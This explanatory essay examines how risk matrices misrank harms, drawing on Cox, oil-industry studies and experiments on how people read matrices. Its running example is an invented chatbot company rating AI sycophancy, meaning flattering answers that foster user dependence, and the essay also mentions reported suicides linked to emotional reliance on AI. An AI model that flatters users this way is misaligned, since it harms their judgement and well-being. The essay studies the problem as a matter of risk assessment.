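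### Cox's conditions for a consistent grid

Cox set out three conditions that a matrix must meet to avoid the worst of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains them.

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in both likelihood and severity can't take a risk from green to red without passing through another colour.
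- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour, at least approximately.

No grid can fully meet the third condition. On a chart with severity along the bottom and probability up the side, risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that falls from left to right. Cell borders are vertical or horizontal, so the curve cuts through cells, and equal risks end up in cells of different colours. Cox therefore enforces the rule only on red and green, and lets the cells in between overlap with both.

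A matrix needs at least three colours because a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. If they shared an edge, the equal-loss curve through the middle of it would slope downwards, so part of the green cell would lie above the curve and part of the red cell below it. Some green risks would then be larger than some red ones, which violates weak consistency.

For a similar reason, no cell in the left column or bottom row can be red. The curve for a very small risk passes through all of these cells, so each contains some risks as small as those in the bottom-left corner. Under all three conditions, these cells must be green, and no cell in the second column or second row can be red. A three-by-three grid then has only one possible colouring, with a single red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four grid also has only one, with four red cells. According to Krisper, a five-by-five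 grid with evenly spaced bands has two possible colourings.

A good pattern of colours doesn't guarantee consistency, because the limits of the bands matter too. The chatbot service's grid has green along both edges and no red next to them. If both axes ran from 0 to 1 in five equal steps, it would pass the test of weak consistency, because the largest green risk would be 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the smallest red one 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. But its bands are uneven, and the top severity band has no upper limit. A 0.1% chance of losing a million life-years scores 5, which is green, with an expected loss of 1,000 life-years. A 30% chance of losing 2 life-years scores 15, which is red, with an expected loss of 0.6.

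Cox's rules can't fix the rating of sycophancy either. They require a green left column, which makes sense when likelihood is a probability, because multiplying a tiny loss by a probability can't make it larger. But if the top likelihood band has to cover 100 million events a year, the top-left cell can contain harms ranging from a few lost seconds to 20,000 life-years, so no single colour could be right for all of them.

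The Met Office, Britain's weather service, departs from the pattern on purpose. Taggart and Wilke point out that it colours some cells in the bottom row yellow, so it can warn of unlikely but very damaging weather. Read literally, the grid would keep the country under a permanent yellow warning, because the chance of severe weather always falls in at least the bottom row. In practice the Met Office requires some small positive likelihood before it issues a warning. A spreadsheet that only looks up a colour can't make the kind of correction that forecasters can make by judgement.

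### Ratings that are worse than guesses

Cox's most damaging result applies to lists of risks in which the frequent ones are mild and the severe ones are rare, which statisticians call a negative correlation between frequency and severity. Vatanpour and colleagues describe his example, a two-by-two grid that rates a risk "high" if both its frequency and severity are high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" otherwise. In the example, frequency falls by exactly as much as severity rises. Suppose the two always add up to 0.75 and "high" starts at 0.5.

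| Severity | Frequency | Severity × frequency | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. A manager who always deals with the medium risk first will therefore choose wrongly each time, and would do better by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time. The grid misrates these risks because the largest products of likelihood and severity lie in the middle of the line, where neither is high.

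The same thing can happen on the chatbot service's grid. The register below adds two risks to the original two, again with invented figures.

| Risk | Expected events per year | Life-years lost per event | Expected yearly loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, per conversation | 100 million | 0.0002 | 20,000 | 5 green |
| Local service failure | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 12 amber |
| Acute incident | 0.03 | 5,000 | 150 | 12 amber |
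| Catastrophe | 0.001 | 5 million | 5,000 | 5 green |

Four risks make six pairs. The scores tie two pairs and put the other four in the wrong order. The scores would do better on a more varied register than this one, which has only four entries and a perfect negative correlation.

Likelihood and severity may still be negatively correlated in real registers. Eight to Late considers negative correlations quite common, because many projects face a mix of frequent small problems and rare large ones. Vatanpour and colleagues add that organisations have already worked to make their most serious hazards rare. Teams probably strengthen the pattern when they compile registers, since they fix frequent, severe problems at once and don't list rare, trivial ones. The remaining risks range from frequent and mild to rare and severe, and an AI company that lists sycophancy beside engineered pandemics has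 an extreme case of this pattern.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 blood-borne infections, chosen because they expected the frequent ones to be mild. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would mean a perfectly opposite order. Even so, the matrix made no ranking errors between colour categories. The Epstein–Barr virus, which it rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, and no infection it rated low exceeded 3.

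The researchers suspected that they saw no reversal because few of the infections fell in the medium and higher categories. They fitted a curve to the data and used it to generate four more risks. Two of these, with values of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated value of 10 was rated low. The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but of limited practical scope in this case, and advised people to use matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. But they measured frequency as a proportion, so the data could not include anything like a harm that occurs 100 million times a year.

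### Thirty papers from the oil industry

To find out how often these flaws turn up in professional work, Thomas and colleagues searched a petroleum engineering database and found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices. They removed those from before 2000, kept the ones that both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use, then dropped papers that repeated the same example, which left 30. The sample shows how supporters of matrices build them, which may differ from what oil companies do in general.

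All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, the layout of the grid allowed a yellow risk to have a larger expected loss than the red ones. In the researchers' example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million. The largest expected loss among the red risks beside it is $11.25 million, from a 45% chance of losing $25 million. None of the papers discussed the known problems with matrices.

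Twenty-five of the papers gave the highest number to the worst band, and five gave it the lowest. Thomas and colleagues applied both numbering methods to a published drilling example with three possible outcomes. The expected losses in the table use the middle of each cost range, but the range for the blowout had no upper limit, so the researchers assumed a figure of $50 million.

| Outcome | Chance | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
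|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1.2 million | 20 (first) | 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $1.25 million | 15 (second) | 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $2.5 million | 12 (third) | 5 (first) |

The blowout has the largest expected loss, but it ranks last under the usual numbering and first when the numbering is reversed. Thomas and colleagues ask how an engineer would defend a safety plan in court if reversing the scale would have produced a different plan.

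They next changed the limits of the bands while keeping the risks the same. They made the width of each band above the first a fixed multiple of the width of the band below it, and then varied that multiple. The ranking changed in three of the four combinations of axis and numbering that they tried. In one of them, the blowout ranked last when the top cost band began at $8.1 million and first when it began at about $13.4 million, though neither limit is more correct than the other.

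Wall reports similar trouble with earthquake damage. He took a complete forecast of costs over 20 years and tried to place it on a grid using three plausible sets of bands. "Catastrophic" began at 40 units of cost in the first set, 25 in the second and 20 in the third. None of the sets placed the forecast clearly in a single cell. With the first, about a third of the probability fell in "marginal" and two thirds in "serious", so an expert would still have had to choose between them.

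The chatbot company could change its own ratings just as easily. If the top severity band began at 4,000 life-years instead of 10,000, the incident would score 15 and turn red. If the lowest band ended at 0.0001 life-years, or about 53 minutes, a harmful answer would move up to severity rank 2, and sycophancy would score 10 and turn amber. People who design grids for fires and crashes have had no reason to separate an hour of lost health from a few days.

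Thomas and colleagues also measured how far scores distort the quantities behind them. They used a "lie factor", an idea from Edward Tufte's work on misleading graphics. It divides the proportional change in the real quantity by the proportional change in the score:

lie factor = (change in value ÷ starting value) ÷ (change in score ÷ starting score)

The lie factor is 1 when a score rises by the same percentage as the quantity it represents. In the drilling matrix, the cost rises from $625,000 in the middle of the third band to $3 million in the middle of the fourth. That is a 380% increase, but the score rises by only 33%, which gives a lie factor of 11.4. The researchers calculated an average lie factor across the bands for nine of the papers. The averages ranged from 1 to 745 for severity and, in the five papers where they could be calculated, from 3 to 5,935 for likelihood. These averages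 exclude the open-ended top bands, whose lie factor is infinite.

On the chatbot service's grid, the midpoint of severity band 3 is 50.5 life-years and that of band 4 is 5,050. Life-years therefore increase by a factor of 99 times the starting value, while the score increases by 0.333 times, which gives a lie factor of about 297. Steps on the likelihood axis have lie factors of only 5 to 13. Because the grid understates differences in severity far more than differences in likelihood, it underrates rare catastrophes relative to frequent, milder harms.

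### How people choose a band

So far the team has placed each risk in its correct band, but real raters are less reliable. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote states that using a matrix is "very subjective" and that ratings vary significantly between raters.

One habit among raters is to avoid the ends of a scale. Thomas and colleagues cite the consultant Douglas Hubbard, who found that 75% of the scores in a set of information-technology projects were either 3 or 4. In the six oil papers with enough data for a similar check, 83% of the likelihood scores and 52% of the severity scores fell in the middle bands. On a five-band axis, an even spread would put 60% in the middle three. Only the likelihood figure suggests some avoidance, and many of the risks may simply have been moderately likely.

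This habit would raise sycophancy's score in the original register. A cautious rater who avoids 5 and 1 would give it 4 × 2 = 8, which is amber. The incident would stay at 3 × 4 = 12, so the two scores would be closer, but sycophancy would still wrongly rank below the incident.

People also read verbal labels differently. Thomas and colleagues describe a study by Budescu and colleagues in which the guidelines defined "very likely" as a probability above 0.9. Participants still gave the phrase values from 0.43 to 0.99, a result Budescu called an "illusion of communication". Those values all fall in the top band on both the running grid, where it begins at 25%, and the drilling matrix, where it begins at 40%. A grid with more bands near the top would put them in different bands.

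The people who write the definitions also disagree. One of the oil papers defined "frequent" as more than once a year, and another as more than once in ten years. One paper defined "improbable" as practically unrealistic, while another used it for incidents that require a rare combination of factors. Ninety-seven per cent of the scoring methods lacked numerical definitions for at least some categories. Taggart and Wilke note that two forecasters who agree on every probability can still issue different warnings if the definitions are loose.

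*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices did not always convey the information better than plain text. The experiments tested a claim that defenders of matrices often make, that a grid makes risks easier to understand, whatever its mathematical faults.

Labels may matter more for a diffuse harm than for other risks. The lowest severity band is often called something like "negligible" or "insignificant". When an assessor gives that label to a single harmful answer, the label is quite accurate, but an executive who later reads "negligible" in the register may think it describes sycophancy as a whole.

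### Which flaws bear hardest on diffuse harms

Most of these problems can raise or lower the rating of any risk. Arbitrary numbering, movable band limits and inconsistent raters would make ratings noisy even in a risk register that listed only fires. That noise alone would not keep diffuse harms at the bottom of the list.

Repairing one flaw at a time can show what causes the misrating. Suppose the team multiplies the middle values of the bands instead of their ranks, which is valid arithmetic on a ratio scale. For the incident, it gets 3% × 5,050 = 151.5 life-years a year, almost exactly the true 150. For sycophancy, rated per conversation, it gets 62.5% × 0.005 = 0.003. The true figure is 20,000, more than six million times as large. Correcting the arithmetic makes the comparison much worse, because multiplying ranks had obscured part of the error. Reliable raters wouldn't help either,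 since the team had already put both risks in the correct bands.

The error comes from combining a capped likelihood score with the severity of a single event. This affects few entries other than diffuse harms. Counting a whole year's harm as one event avoids the error, but puts the harm in the top band, which has no upper limit.

The matrix also underrates rare catastrophes, which sit at the opposite corner of the grid. The invented catastrophe has an expected loss of 5,000 life-years a year and also scores 5, because that is the highest score possible in the bottom row. Safety teams that want more attention for extreme risks therefore have much the same complaint about the matrix as those that want more attention for sycophancy.

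## Redesigning the matrix, and the case for keeping it

Many organisations still use risk matrices despite this criticism, and some risk specialists think they are right to. A company could also keep the matrix but change the axes and the scoring. A few changes would put sycophancy and the acute incident in the right order, provided the team's estimates are roughly correct.

### The defence of matrices

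Julian Talbot, a security risk specialist who helped build commercial software for making matrices, is one of the method's more active defenders. In *What's right with risk matrices*, Talbot (2017) argues that a matrix is quick, needs little data and gets people in a workshop to discuss risks in the same terms. He thinks this discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also argues that the numbers in the cells show only relative priority, and that it seldom matters whether a risk is third or fourth because any risk in the top ten needs attention.

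Talbot wants teams that use a matrix to also describe each risk precisely, define their bands, and separately compare the costs and benefits of possible measures. In his example, a leaking pipe in an office kitchen could make someone slip. The assessors first rate this as unlikely, then find more than seven such accidents in ten years of incident reports. The corrected rating is still only "low", but the company should fix the pipe because a plumber costs so little.

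In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023) replies that many critics analyse badly built matrices, rate vaguely described risks, or assume that people use matrices alone. He objects to the drilling example from Thomas and colleagues because a "blowout" can have many causes and consequences, and no method could rate it consistently without more detail. Cox wrote that matrices should be used "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", and Talbot points out that this is not a call to ban them.

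Talbot thinks scores cluster in the middle of the grid because most risks organisations list really are moderate. Frequent, mild risks, for example, probably have controls that make them less frequent.

Some of these replies are convincing, but they don't justify the rating of sycophancy. The team at the invented chatbot service described a clear scenario and put both risks in the correct bands, but still ranked them in the wrong order. The top-ten argument applies only to risks that reach the top ten, and a risk with a score of 5 may not. An assessor also can't assume that a frequent, mild harm already has controls, since OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025.

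Talbot has also changed his position on the arithmetic. In his 2017 article, he says that adding ranks and multiplying them give the same priorities, but in his 2023 article, he says that multiplying sets matrices up to fail. The two methods can give different priorities. A risk with ranks 5 and 1 scores higher than one with ranks 2 and 3 if the team adds the ranks (6 to 5), but lower if it multiplies them (5 to 6).

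There is little evidence that matrices lead to better decisions. Talbot notes that many successful organisations use them but found no evidence linking their use to an organisation's long-term survival. According to a summary from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Thomas and colleagues looked for published studies showing that matrices improve risk management and found none. Krisper argues for quantitative methods instead.

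Talbot's best point is that critics seldom suggest an alternative that takes as little effort as the matrix for everyday tasks such as planning a trip or lifting heavy boxes. But a company with 100 million users has the staff and data to do better.

### Five repairs

The table lists five changes that a company could make without giving up the grid.

| Repair | Flaw it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
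| Logarithmic bands on both axes | Wide or open-ended bands hide large differences | Risks in one cell can still differ a hundredfold |
| Expected events per year instead of the chance of at least one | Likelihood stops rising at about one event a year | Someone has to estimate the number of events |
| Adding ranks, with equal steps on both axes | Multiplied ranks can put risks in the wrong order | A one-point difference may mean nothing |
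| Severity bands for the whole population | The team rates a diffuse harm by a single conversation | The total doesn't show who bears the loss |
| A separate rating for the number of people affected | Readers can't tell a harm to millions from a harm to a few | The number doesn't show how badly each person fares |

On a logarithmic scale, each band starts at a fixed multiple of the one before, such as ten times. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends such scales because they separate hazards better when the smallest and largest are very far apart. The UK Ministry of Defence says matrices with numerical axes usually use them, with bands that typically differ by a factor of ten. The chatbot service's grid is already roughly logarithmic, but each severity band starts at 100 times the one before, while each likelihood band starts at only about five times the one before.

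Equal steps make it legitimate to add ranks. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log (events per year × loss per event) = log (events per year) + log (loss per event)

If each rank on both axes stands for a factor of ten, adding two ranks roughly multiplies the quantities behind them. But with the old bands, adding would still wrongly rank sycophancy (5 + 1 = 6) below the incident (3 + 4 = 7).

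The likelihood axis also has to show the number of events, up to at least 100 million, instead of the chance of at least one. Companies are free to make this change. The consultancy Primatech notes that process safety, the field concerned with accidents at industrial plants, has no industry or government standard for matrices, so companies design their own.

### The register on a repaired grid

Suppose the chatbot company adopts the first three repairs. On both scales, each rank then starts ten times higher than the one before. Likelihood rank 1 starts at 0.001 events a year, rank 4 at one, and rank 12 at 100 million. Severity rank 1 starts at 0.0001 healthy life-years per event, and rank 11 at a million. The next table applies this grid to the four risks from the extended register.

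| Risk | Events per year | Life-years lost per event | Expected yearly loss | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 100 million | 0.0002 | 20,000 | 5 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| Catastrophe | 0.001 | 5 million | 5,000 | 5 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Acute incident | 0.03 | 5,000 | 150 | 12 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Local service failure | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 12 | 3 + 6 = 9 |

The new scores put all four risks in the right order. They also correct the rating of the rare catastrophe, which the old grid underrated as badly as it did sycophancy.

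Each score now corresponds to a range of expected losses. A score of 13 means between 10,000 and a million life-years a year, and a score of 12 means between 1,000 and 100,000. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so a risk that scores one point higher could still be the smaller one. A risk that scores two points higher is always larger, if the estimates are right. Sycophancy and the catastrophe are therefore best treated as roughly level, especially since lowering the estimate of harmful answers from 100 million to 99 million would give both a score of 12.

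The repaired grid also makes it much harder to choose a rating by choosing the unit of assessment.

| Unit | Events per year | Life-years lost per event | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful answer | 100 million | 0.0002 | 5 green | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| One minute of the whole service | 525,600 | 0.04 | 10 amber | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| One day of the whole service | 365 | 55 | 15 red | 6 + 6 = 12 |
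| One year of the whole service | 1 | 20,000 | 25 red | 4 + 9 = 13 |

A larger unit makes each event more severe but proportionally less frequent, so rounding can change the sum of the two scores by at most one point. On the old grid, changing the unit moved sycophancy from the bottom of the register to the top.

The last row uses the fourth repair, which rates severity by the year's total loss across all users. On the old grid, this repair exaggerated small harms because any loss above one life-year that was certain to occur was rated red. On the new grid, a service whose 10,000 users together lose 2 life-years a year would score 4 + 5 = 9, below the incident's 10.

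The drawback of the new grid is that its 12 likelihood bands and 11 severity bands make 132 cells, which is a lot to put on a slide. If each band spanned a factor of 100 instead of 10, there would be only 36 cells, but the largest risk in a cell could be 10,000 times the smallest. With the narrower bands the ratio is 100, which the Ministry of Defence considers too coarse for fine comparisons. The safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm, in *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015), suggests using continuous axes, so that each risk is a point on a chart rather than an entry in a cell.

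### How many people, and can anyone put it right?

The fifth repair has a model in human rights policy. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, ask companies to judge a harm's severity by its scale, its scope and whether anyone can remedy it. Scale means how grave the harm is for a person who suffers it, and scope means how many people suffer it. A harm is hard to remedy if the company can't restore people to a position at least equivalent to their earlier one. According to the UN's guidance, a harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone.

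The EU's Digital Services Act uses similar factors. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the severity and probability of systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The law's explanatory text suggests considering whether a harm could affect many people or be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.

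The invented service's two risks look very different on these three measures.

| | Sycophancy | Acute incident |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Slight for most users, possibly grave for a few | Death |
| Scope | Up to 64 million users a year | 100 users, if it happens |
| Remedy | The company can replace the model, but can't undo what users have already done | None for those who die |

OpenAI's criterion for "irremediable" harm leaves open whether fixing the model is enough. Under the UN principles it isn't, because they define remedy in terms of the people harmed. However, most of the small losses in the example may be easy to put right or need no remedy at all.

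Under the principles, companies that have to set priorities should start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. A slow harm could meet the second condition before anyone has shown that the total harm is large. However, the principles cover harm to human rights, so a lawyer would have to argue that everyday flattery affects one of those rights, such as the right to health.

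A scope rating should stay in its own column and not be multiplied into the score. If severity already covers all users, multiplying it by scope counts the same people twice. If severity covers one user, multiplying by scope could push trivial changes that affect everyone, such as an ugly new typeface, to the top of the register.

Some severity scales include the number of people affected in their bands. In a survey of AI experts, the research group MIT FutureTech used a scale on which a privacy breach is "minor" if it affects up to 1,000 people, "substantial" up to a million and "severe" above that. It has no comparable bands for people who become dependent on a chatbot.

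### Whether people can read it

A repaired grid is useful only if readers of the register understand it, and logarithmic scales are hard even for scientists. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% of respondents correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic scales.

Their own two experiments tested ways to make such scales clearer. British adults saw one or two imaginary flood risks, either on a matrix or in a short text. The likelihood bands came from the UK's National Risk Register and match those on the chatbot service's original grid. Participants answered easy questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required comparing risks across unequal bands.

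In the first experiment, 1,426 people each used one of four designs. Average scores on the harder questions were 7.60 out of 18 for a standard matrix, 7.20 for one with square cells, 7.75 for one whose cells grew larger towards the top right, and 7.21 for text. Only the matrix with growing cells was significantly better than text, and the difference was small.

In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, the researchers also varied the labels on the bands. Some participants saw the usual 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show that each band stands for five times as much as the one before. The researchers explained the bands either in a separate key or directly on the axes (or in the text). The table gives the average scores out of 18.

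| Labels and explanation | Standard matrix | Matrix with growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5, built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625, built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the largest difference, raising the average from 7.61 to 10.39. Part of the gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer by reading the labels. Most of the gain remained when the researchers left those questions out.

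Text with the better labels and a separate key did as well as either matrix. Across all versions, neither matrix scored significantly higher than text in pairwise comparisons on the harder questions, but both did when the researchers included the easy ones. So a grid may help people look up one risk more than it helps them compare two.

These labels also suit a repaired grid, because multiplying them puts risks in the same order as adding ranks. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that numbers like 625 can make a rough estimate look precise, but they think vague words are more dangerous. More participants preferred the 1-to-5 labels (42%) than the new ones (35%).

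The results may not carry over to a company's risk team. Most participants had no experience with matrices, and those with experience seemed comfortable with the standard design. Nobody had to compare 20 or 30 risks at once, a task for which a grid should be more useful than text.

Both experiments also asked people whether a city should make a flood less likely or less damaging, when both options cost the same and moved the risk by one cell. People slightly preferred to reduce the damage. In the first experiment, the average was 0.09 on a scale from −1 (always reduce likelihood) to 1 (always reduce damage), and no matrix design changed this. The preference is weak, but it would work against efforts to reduce sycophancy, because a company does that mainly by making harmful answers less likely.

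Proto, Recchia and colleagues published later trials on colour in 2023 as *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?* According to Sutherland and Protopopescu in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, the main result was that people favoured measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people, who are the most likely to use matrices at work, showed this bias most. The researchers advise against colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. The blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation* adds that this advice matters most where the categories have no clear numerical limits, which makes the colours somewhat arbitrary.

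At the chatbot company, this bias would favour making the incident much rarer over cutting sycophancy by 40%. Making the incident much rarer moves it from amber to green on the original grid. Cutting sycophancy saves far more life-years, but it stays red if the company rates a year of the whole service. Shading can have similar effects on maps. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025) reports evidence that people read darker areas of wildfire maps as more dangerous.

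### Asking experts for a spread of outcomes

A more radical change is to stop asking raters to choose a single cell. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks in late 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming practical, cost-effective safety measures. In two further rounds, they saw the group's anonymous answers and could revise their own.

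This format suits a harm like sycophancy better than a single cell does. An expert who expects slight harm to most people but suspects something much worse can express both views. Experts also rate every risk over the same time frame, and nobody has to decide whether one conversation counts as an event.

The list did not include sycophancy. The closest entry was "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers people who trust AI systems too much, treat them as human or become dependent on them. It ranked 20th of 24 by average severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference: experts may pick prominent risks outside their own field, or they may worry about things that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

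The second explanation is plausible because the scale has no area for psychological harm, although the researchers say they wanted a scale that could cover it. Its ten areas cover injury and death, damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, lost money, harmful content, discrimination, rights, democracy and privacy. An expert who expected chatbots to make millions of people lonelier or worse at judging their own conduct would have had to rate that in terms of deaths, money or rights.

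The experts' comments show some of them doing this. One expert, rating the loss of human autonomy, gave severe harm a 10% chance and cited suicides linked to emotional reliance on AI. Another, rating overreliance, pointed to lawyers who had filed briefs with invented citations, and said a single case could cost $10,000, the limit for "negligible" financial loss. A third wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing".

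Financial losses, by contrast, are easy to add up on this scale. One expert calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the $100 billion threshold for "catastrophic", even if society as a whole were better off. A diffuse loss of income can therefore reach the top level, but the scale has no direct way to count a diffuse loss of well-being.

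The gap between 20th and eighth is still weak evidence that experts underrated overreliance. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern, so the two rankings came from different groups. The average severities were also close together, with the top five risks all scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so a small change in the scale could move a risk several places. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may find the thresholds easier to imagine for security risks than for gradual social changes.

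MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the survey calculates average severity by numbering the levels 1 to 5 and weighting each number by its probability. This brings back an old problem, because it treats ranks as quantities. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" physical harm gets an average of 3 and kills at most 99 people. A risk with a 60% chance of negligible harm and a 40% chance of catastrophe gets a lower average, (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 5) = 2.6, although its expected death toll is above 400,000.

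A chart on the same page plots average severity against the probability of at least substantial harm. It looks like a risk matrix, but both axes come from the same set of answers, so they don't separate how often a harm happens from how bad it is. A company that copies the survey's questions should keep the full spread of answers and avoid ranking risks by the average alone.

### What no redesign repairs

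Even a redesigned matrix can't match a numerical ranking perfectly, as Eight to Late (2009) concludes from Cox's work. Logarithmic axes straighten the curves that join equal risks, but the lines still cut through cells. Better bands only make the resulting errors smaller and easier to predict.

Logarithmic scores are also a poor guide to spending. On the repaired grid, cutting sycophancy's yearly burden by 55% lowers its score from 13 to 12 and saves 11,000 life-years a year. Cutting the incident's yearly chance from 3% to 0.9% lowers its score from 10 to 9 and saves 105 life-years a year. Both scores fall by one point because a point represents a proportional change in risk, not a fixed number of life-years.

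A new grid also can't supply missing evidence. The example assumes that each harmful answer takes away an average of 1.75 hours of healthy life. If the true average were one second, the yearly burden would be about 3 life-years, and sycophancy would score 9 when rated by the year. The plausible scores would then run from 9 to 13, the whole range of the register. The team can at least show this uncertainty. Talbot suggests varying the size of symbols to show how confident the assessors are, and Goerlandt and Reniers have reviewed other ways to show uncertainty on risk diagrams.

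To place sycophancy on the repaired grid, a team must first estimate how many harmful answers the service gives and how much harm each one does. It can then multiply the two estimates and record the expected loss, with its range, beside the score in the register.

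## Whether many small harms can be added together

Multiplying a small loss by a large number of users rests on two assumptions. The factual assumption is that a hundred million small effects do as much damage as the calculated total. The moral assumption is that small losses to many people can matter as much as large losses to a few. Epidemiologists and radiation experts have tested the first assumption on other harms, and philosophers have argued over the second since at least the 1980s.

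### How harm builds up in one person

Users of the hypothetical service get an average of one harmful answer a year (50 conversations × 2%), but some get several. How much harm the later answers do depends on the dose–response relationship, which describes how harm changes with exposure.

If harm is proportional to exposure, every answer does the same damage, and the total depends only on how many answers the service gives. If there is a threshold, a user's first few harmful answers do no damage, perhaps because people shrug off occasional flattery. Harm can also reinforce itself, for example if each answer makes the user trust the chatbot more and consult friends less.

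The next table applies these shapes to the running example. In the threshold row, a user's first three harmful answers in a year do no harm, and each later one removes 0.0002 healthy life-years. In the self-reinforcing row, the first harmful answer removes 0.0002 healthy life-years, and each later one does 50% more harm than the one before. The last column keeps the total at 5 billion conversations but gives a tenth of the users 275 conversations each and everyone else 25.

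| Shape | Yearly loss if everyone has 50 conversations | Yearly loss if a tenth of users have 275 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Threshold | 430 | 5,300 |
| Self-reinforcing | 26,000 | 68,000 |

The number of harmful answers is about 100 million in every case, yet the largest total is more than 150 times the smallest. How the conversations are divided among users doesn't affect the total if harm is proportional, but otherwise affects it greatly. In the last column, the heavy users suffer 55% of the loss in the proportional case, 85% in the self-reinforcing case and nearly all of it if there is a threshold. A higher threshold could reverse the ranking of the two risks. If the first five harmful answers had no effect and everyone had 50 conversations, sycophancy would cause the loss of 11 life-years a year, compared with 150 for the acute incident.

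A team that knew the true average loss per harmful answer across its whole service could multiply it by the number of harmful answers to get the total, however harm varies with use. In practice, the average will come from a study whose participants used a chatbot more or less than ordinary users do. An experiment with a single conversation would miss most of a self-reinforcing harm, and a trial of heavy users would exaggerate the harm to light users if harm begins only above some threshold of use.

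Chatbot trials don't establish which shape applies to sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of daily use had effects that a single conversation did not, and that their moderately warm model had stronger effects than their warmest one. Assuming a straight line is therefore a guess. Harm could also level off as people learn to discount praise from a machine.

### Many people at small risk

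The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained in 1985 why a small risk to many people can produce more cases of a disease than a large risk to a few. One of his examples was Down's syndrome, which becomes more likely as mothers get older. In the data he used, the risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and at least 13 per 1,000 for mothers of 40 and over. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all births, and so had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, while mothers of 40 and over had 1% of the births and 13% of the cases.

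Heart attacks followed a similar pattern. In a British prevention trial, 22% of the men who had both early signs of heart disease and other risk factors had a heart attack within five years. But these men made up only 2% of those in the trial and had only 12% of the heart attacks.

Rose distinguished two ways to prevent disease. Doctors can look for the people at highest risk and treat them, or a society can reduce everyone's exposure a little. Similarly, a chatbot company can try to detect users in crisis and answer them with special care, or it can make the model less flattering for everybody. Rose expected many diseases to need both approaches for a long time, but gave priority to removing the underlying cause, because new high-risk people will keep appearing while it remains.

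He also described a drawback he called the prevention paradox, in which a measure can do a population a lot of good while offering little to each person in it. People then have little reason to cooperate. Making an AI less sycophantic, for example, takes away something a user may enjoy every day in return for a benefit they will probably never notice.

Small side effects add up just as small benefits do. Rose cited a World Health Organization trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. He worried less about measures that remove an unusual exposure, such as smoking, than about measures that add something new. Reducing flattery is mostly a measure of the first kind, but it might also take away comfort that some users depend on.

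Rose also wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited differences would separate those who got it from those who didn't. Researchers have the same difficulty when they compare users of chatbots that all flatter people. They may learn who is most susceptible to flattery but miss its effect on everyone.

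### Moving the whole curve

A small change in a population's average can have a surprisingly large effect at the extremes. Suppose scores for some mental-health problem follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and doctors regard anyone more than two standard deviations above the average as seriously ill. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations, the share of people who count as seriously ill is

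1 − Φ(2) = 2.28%.

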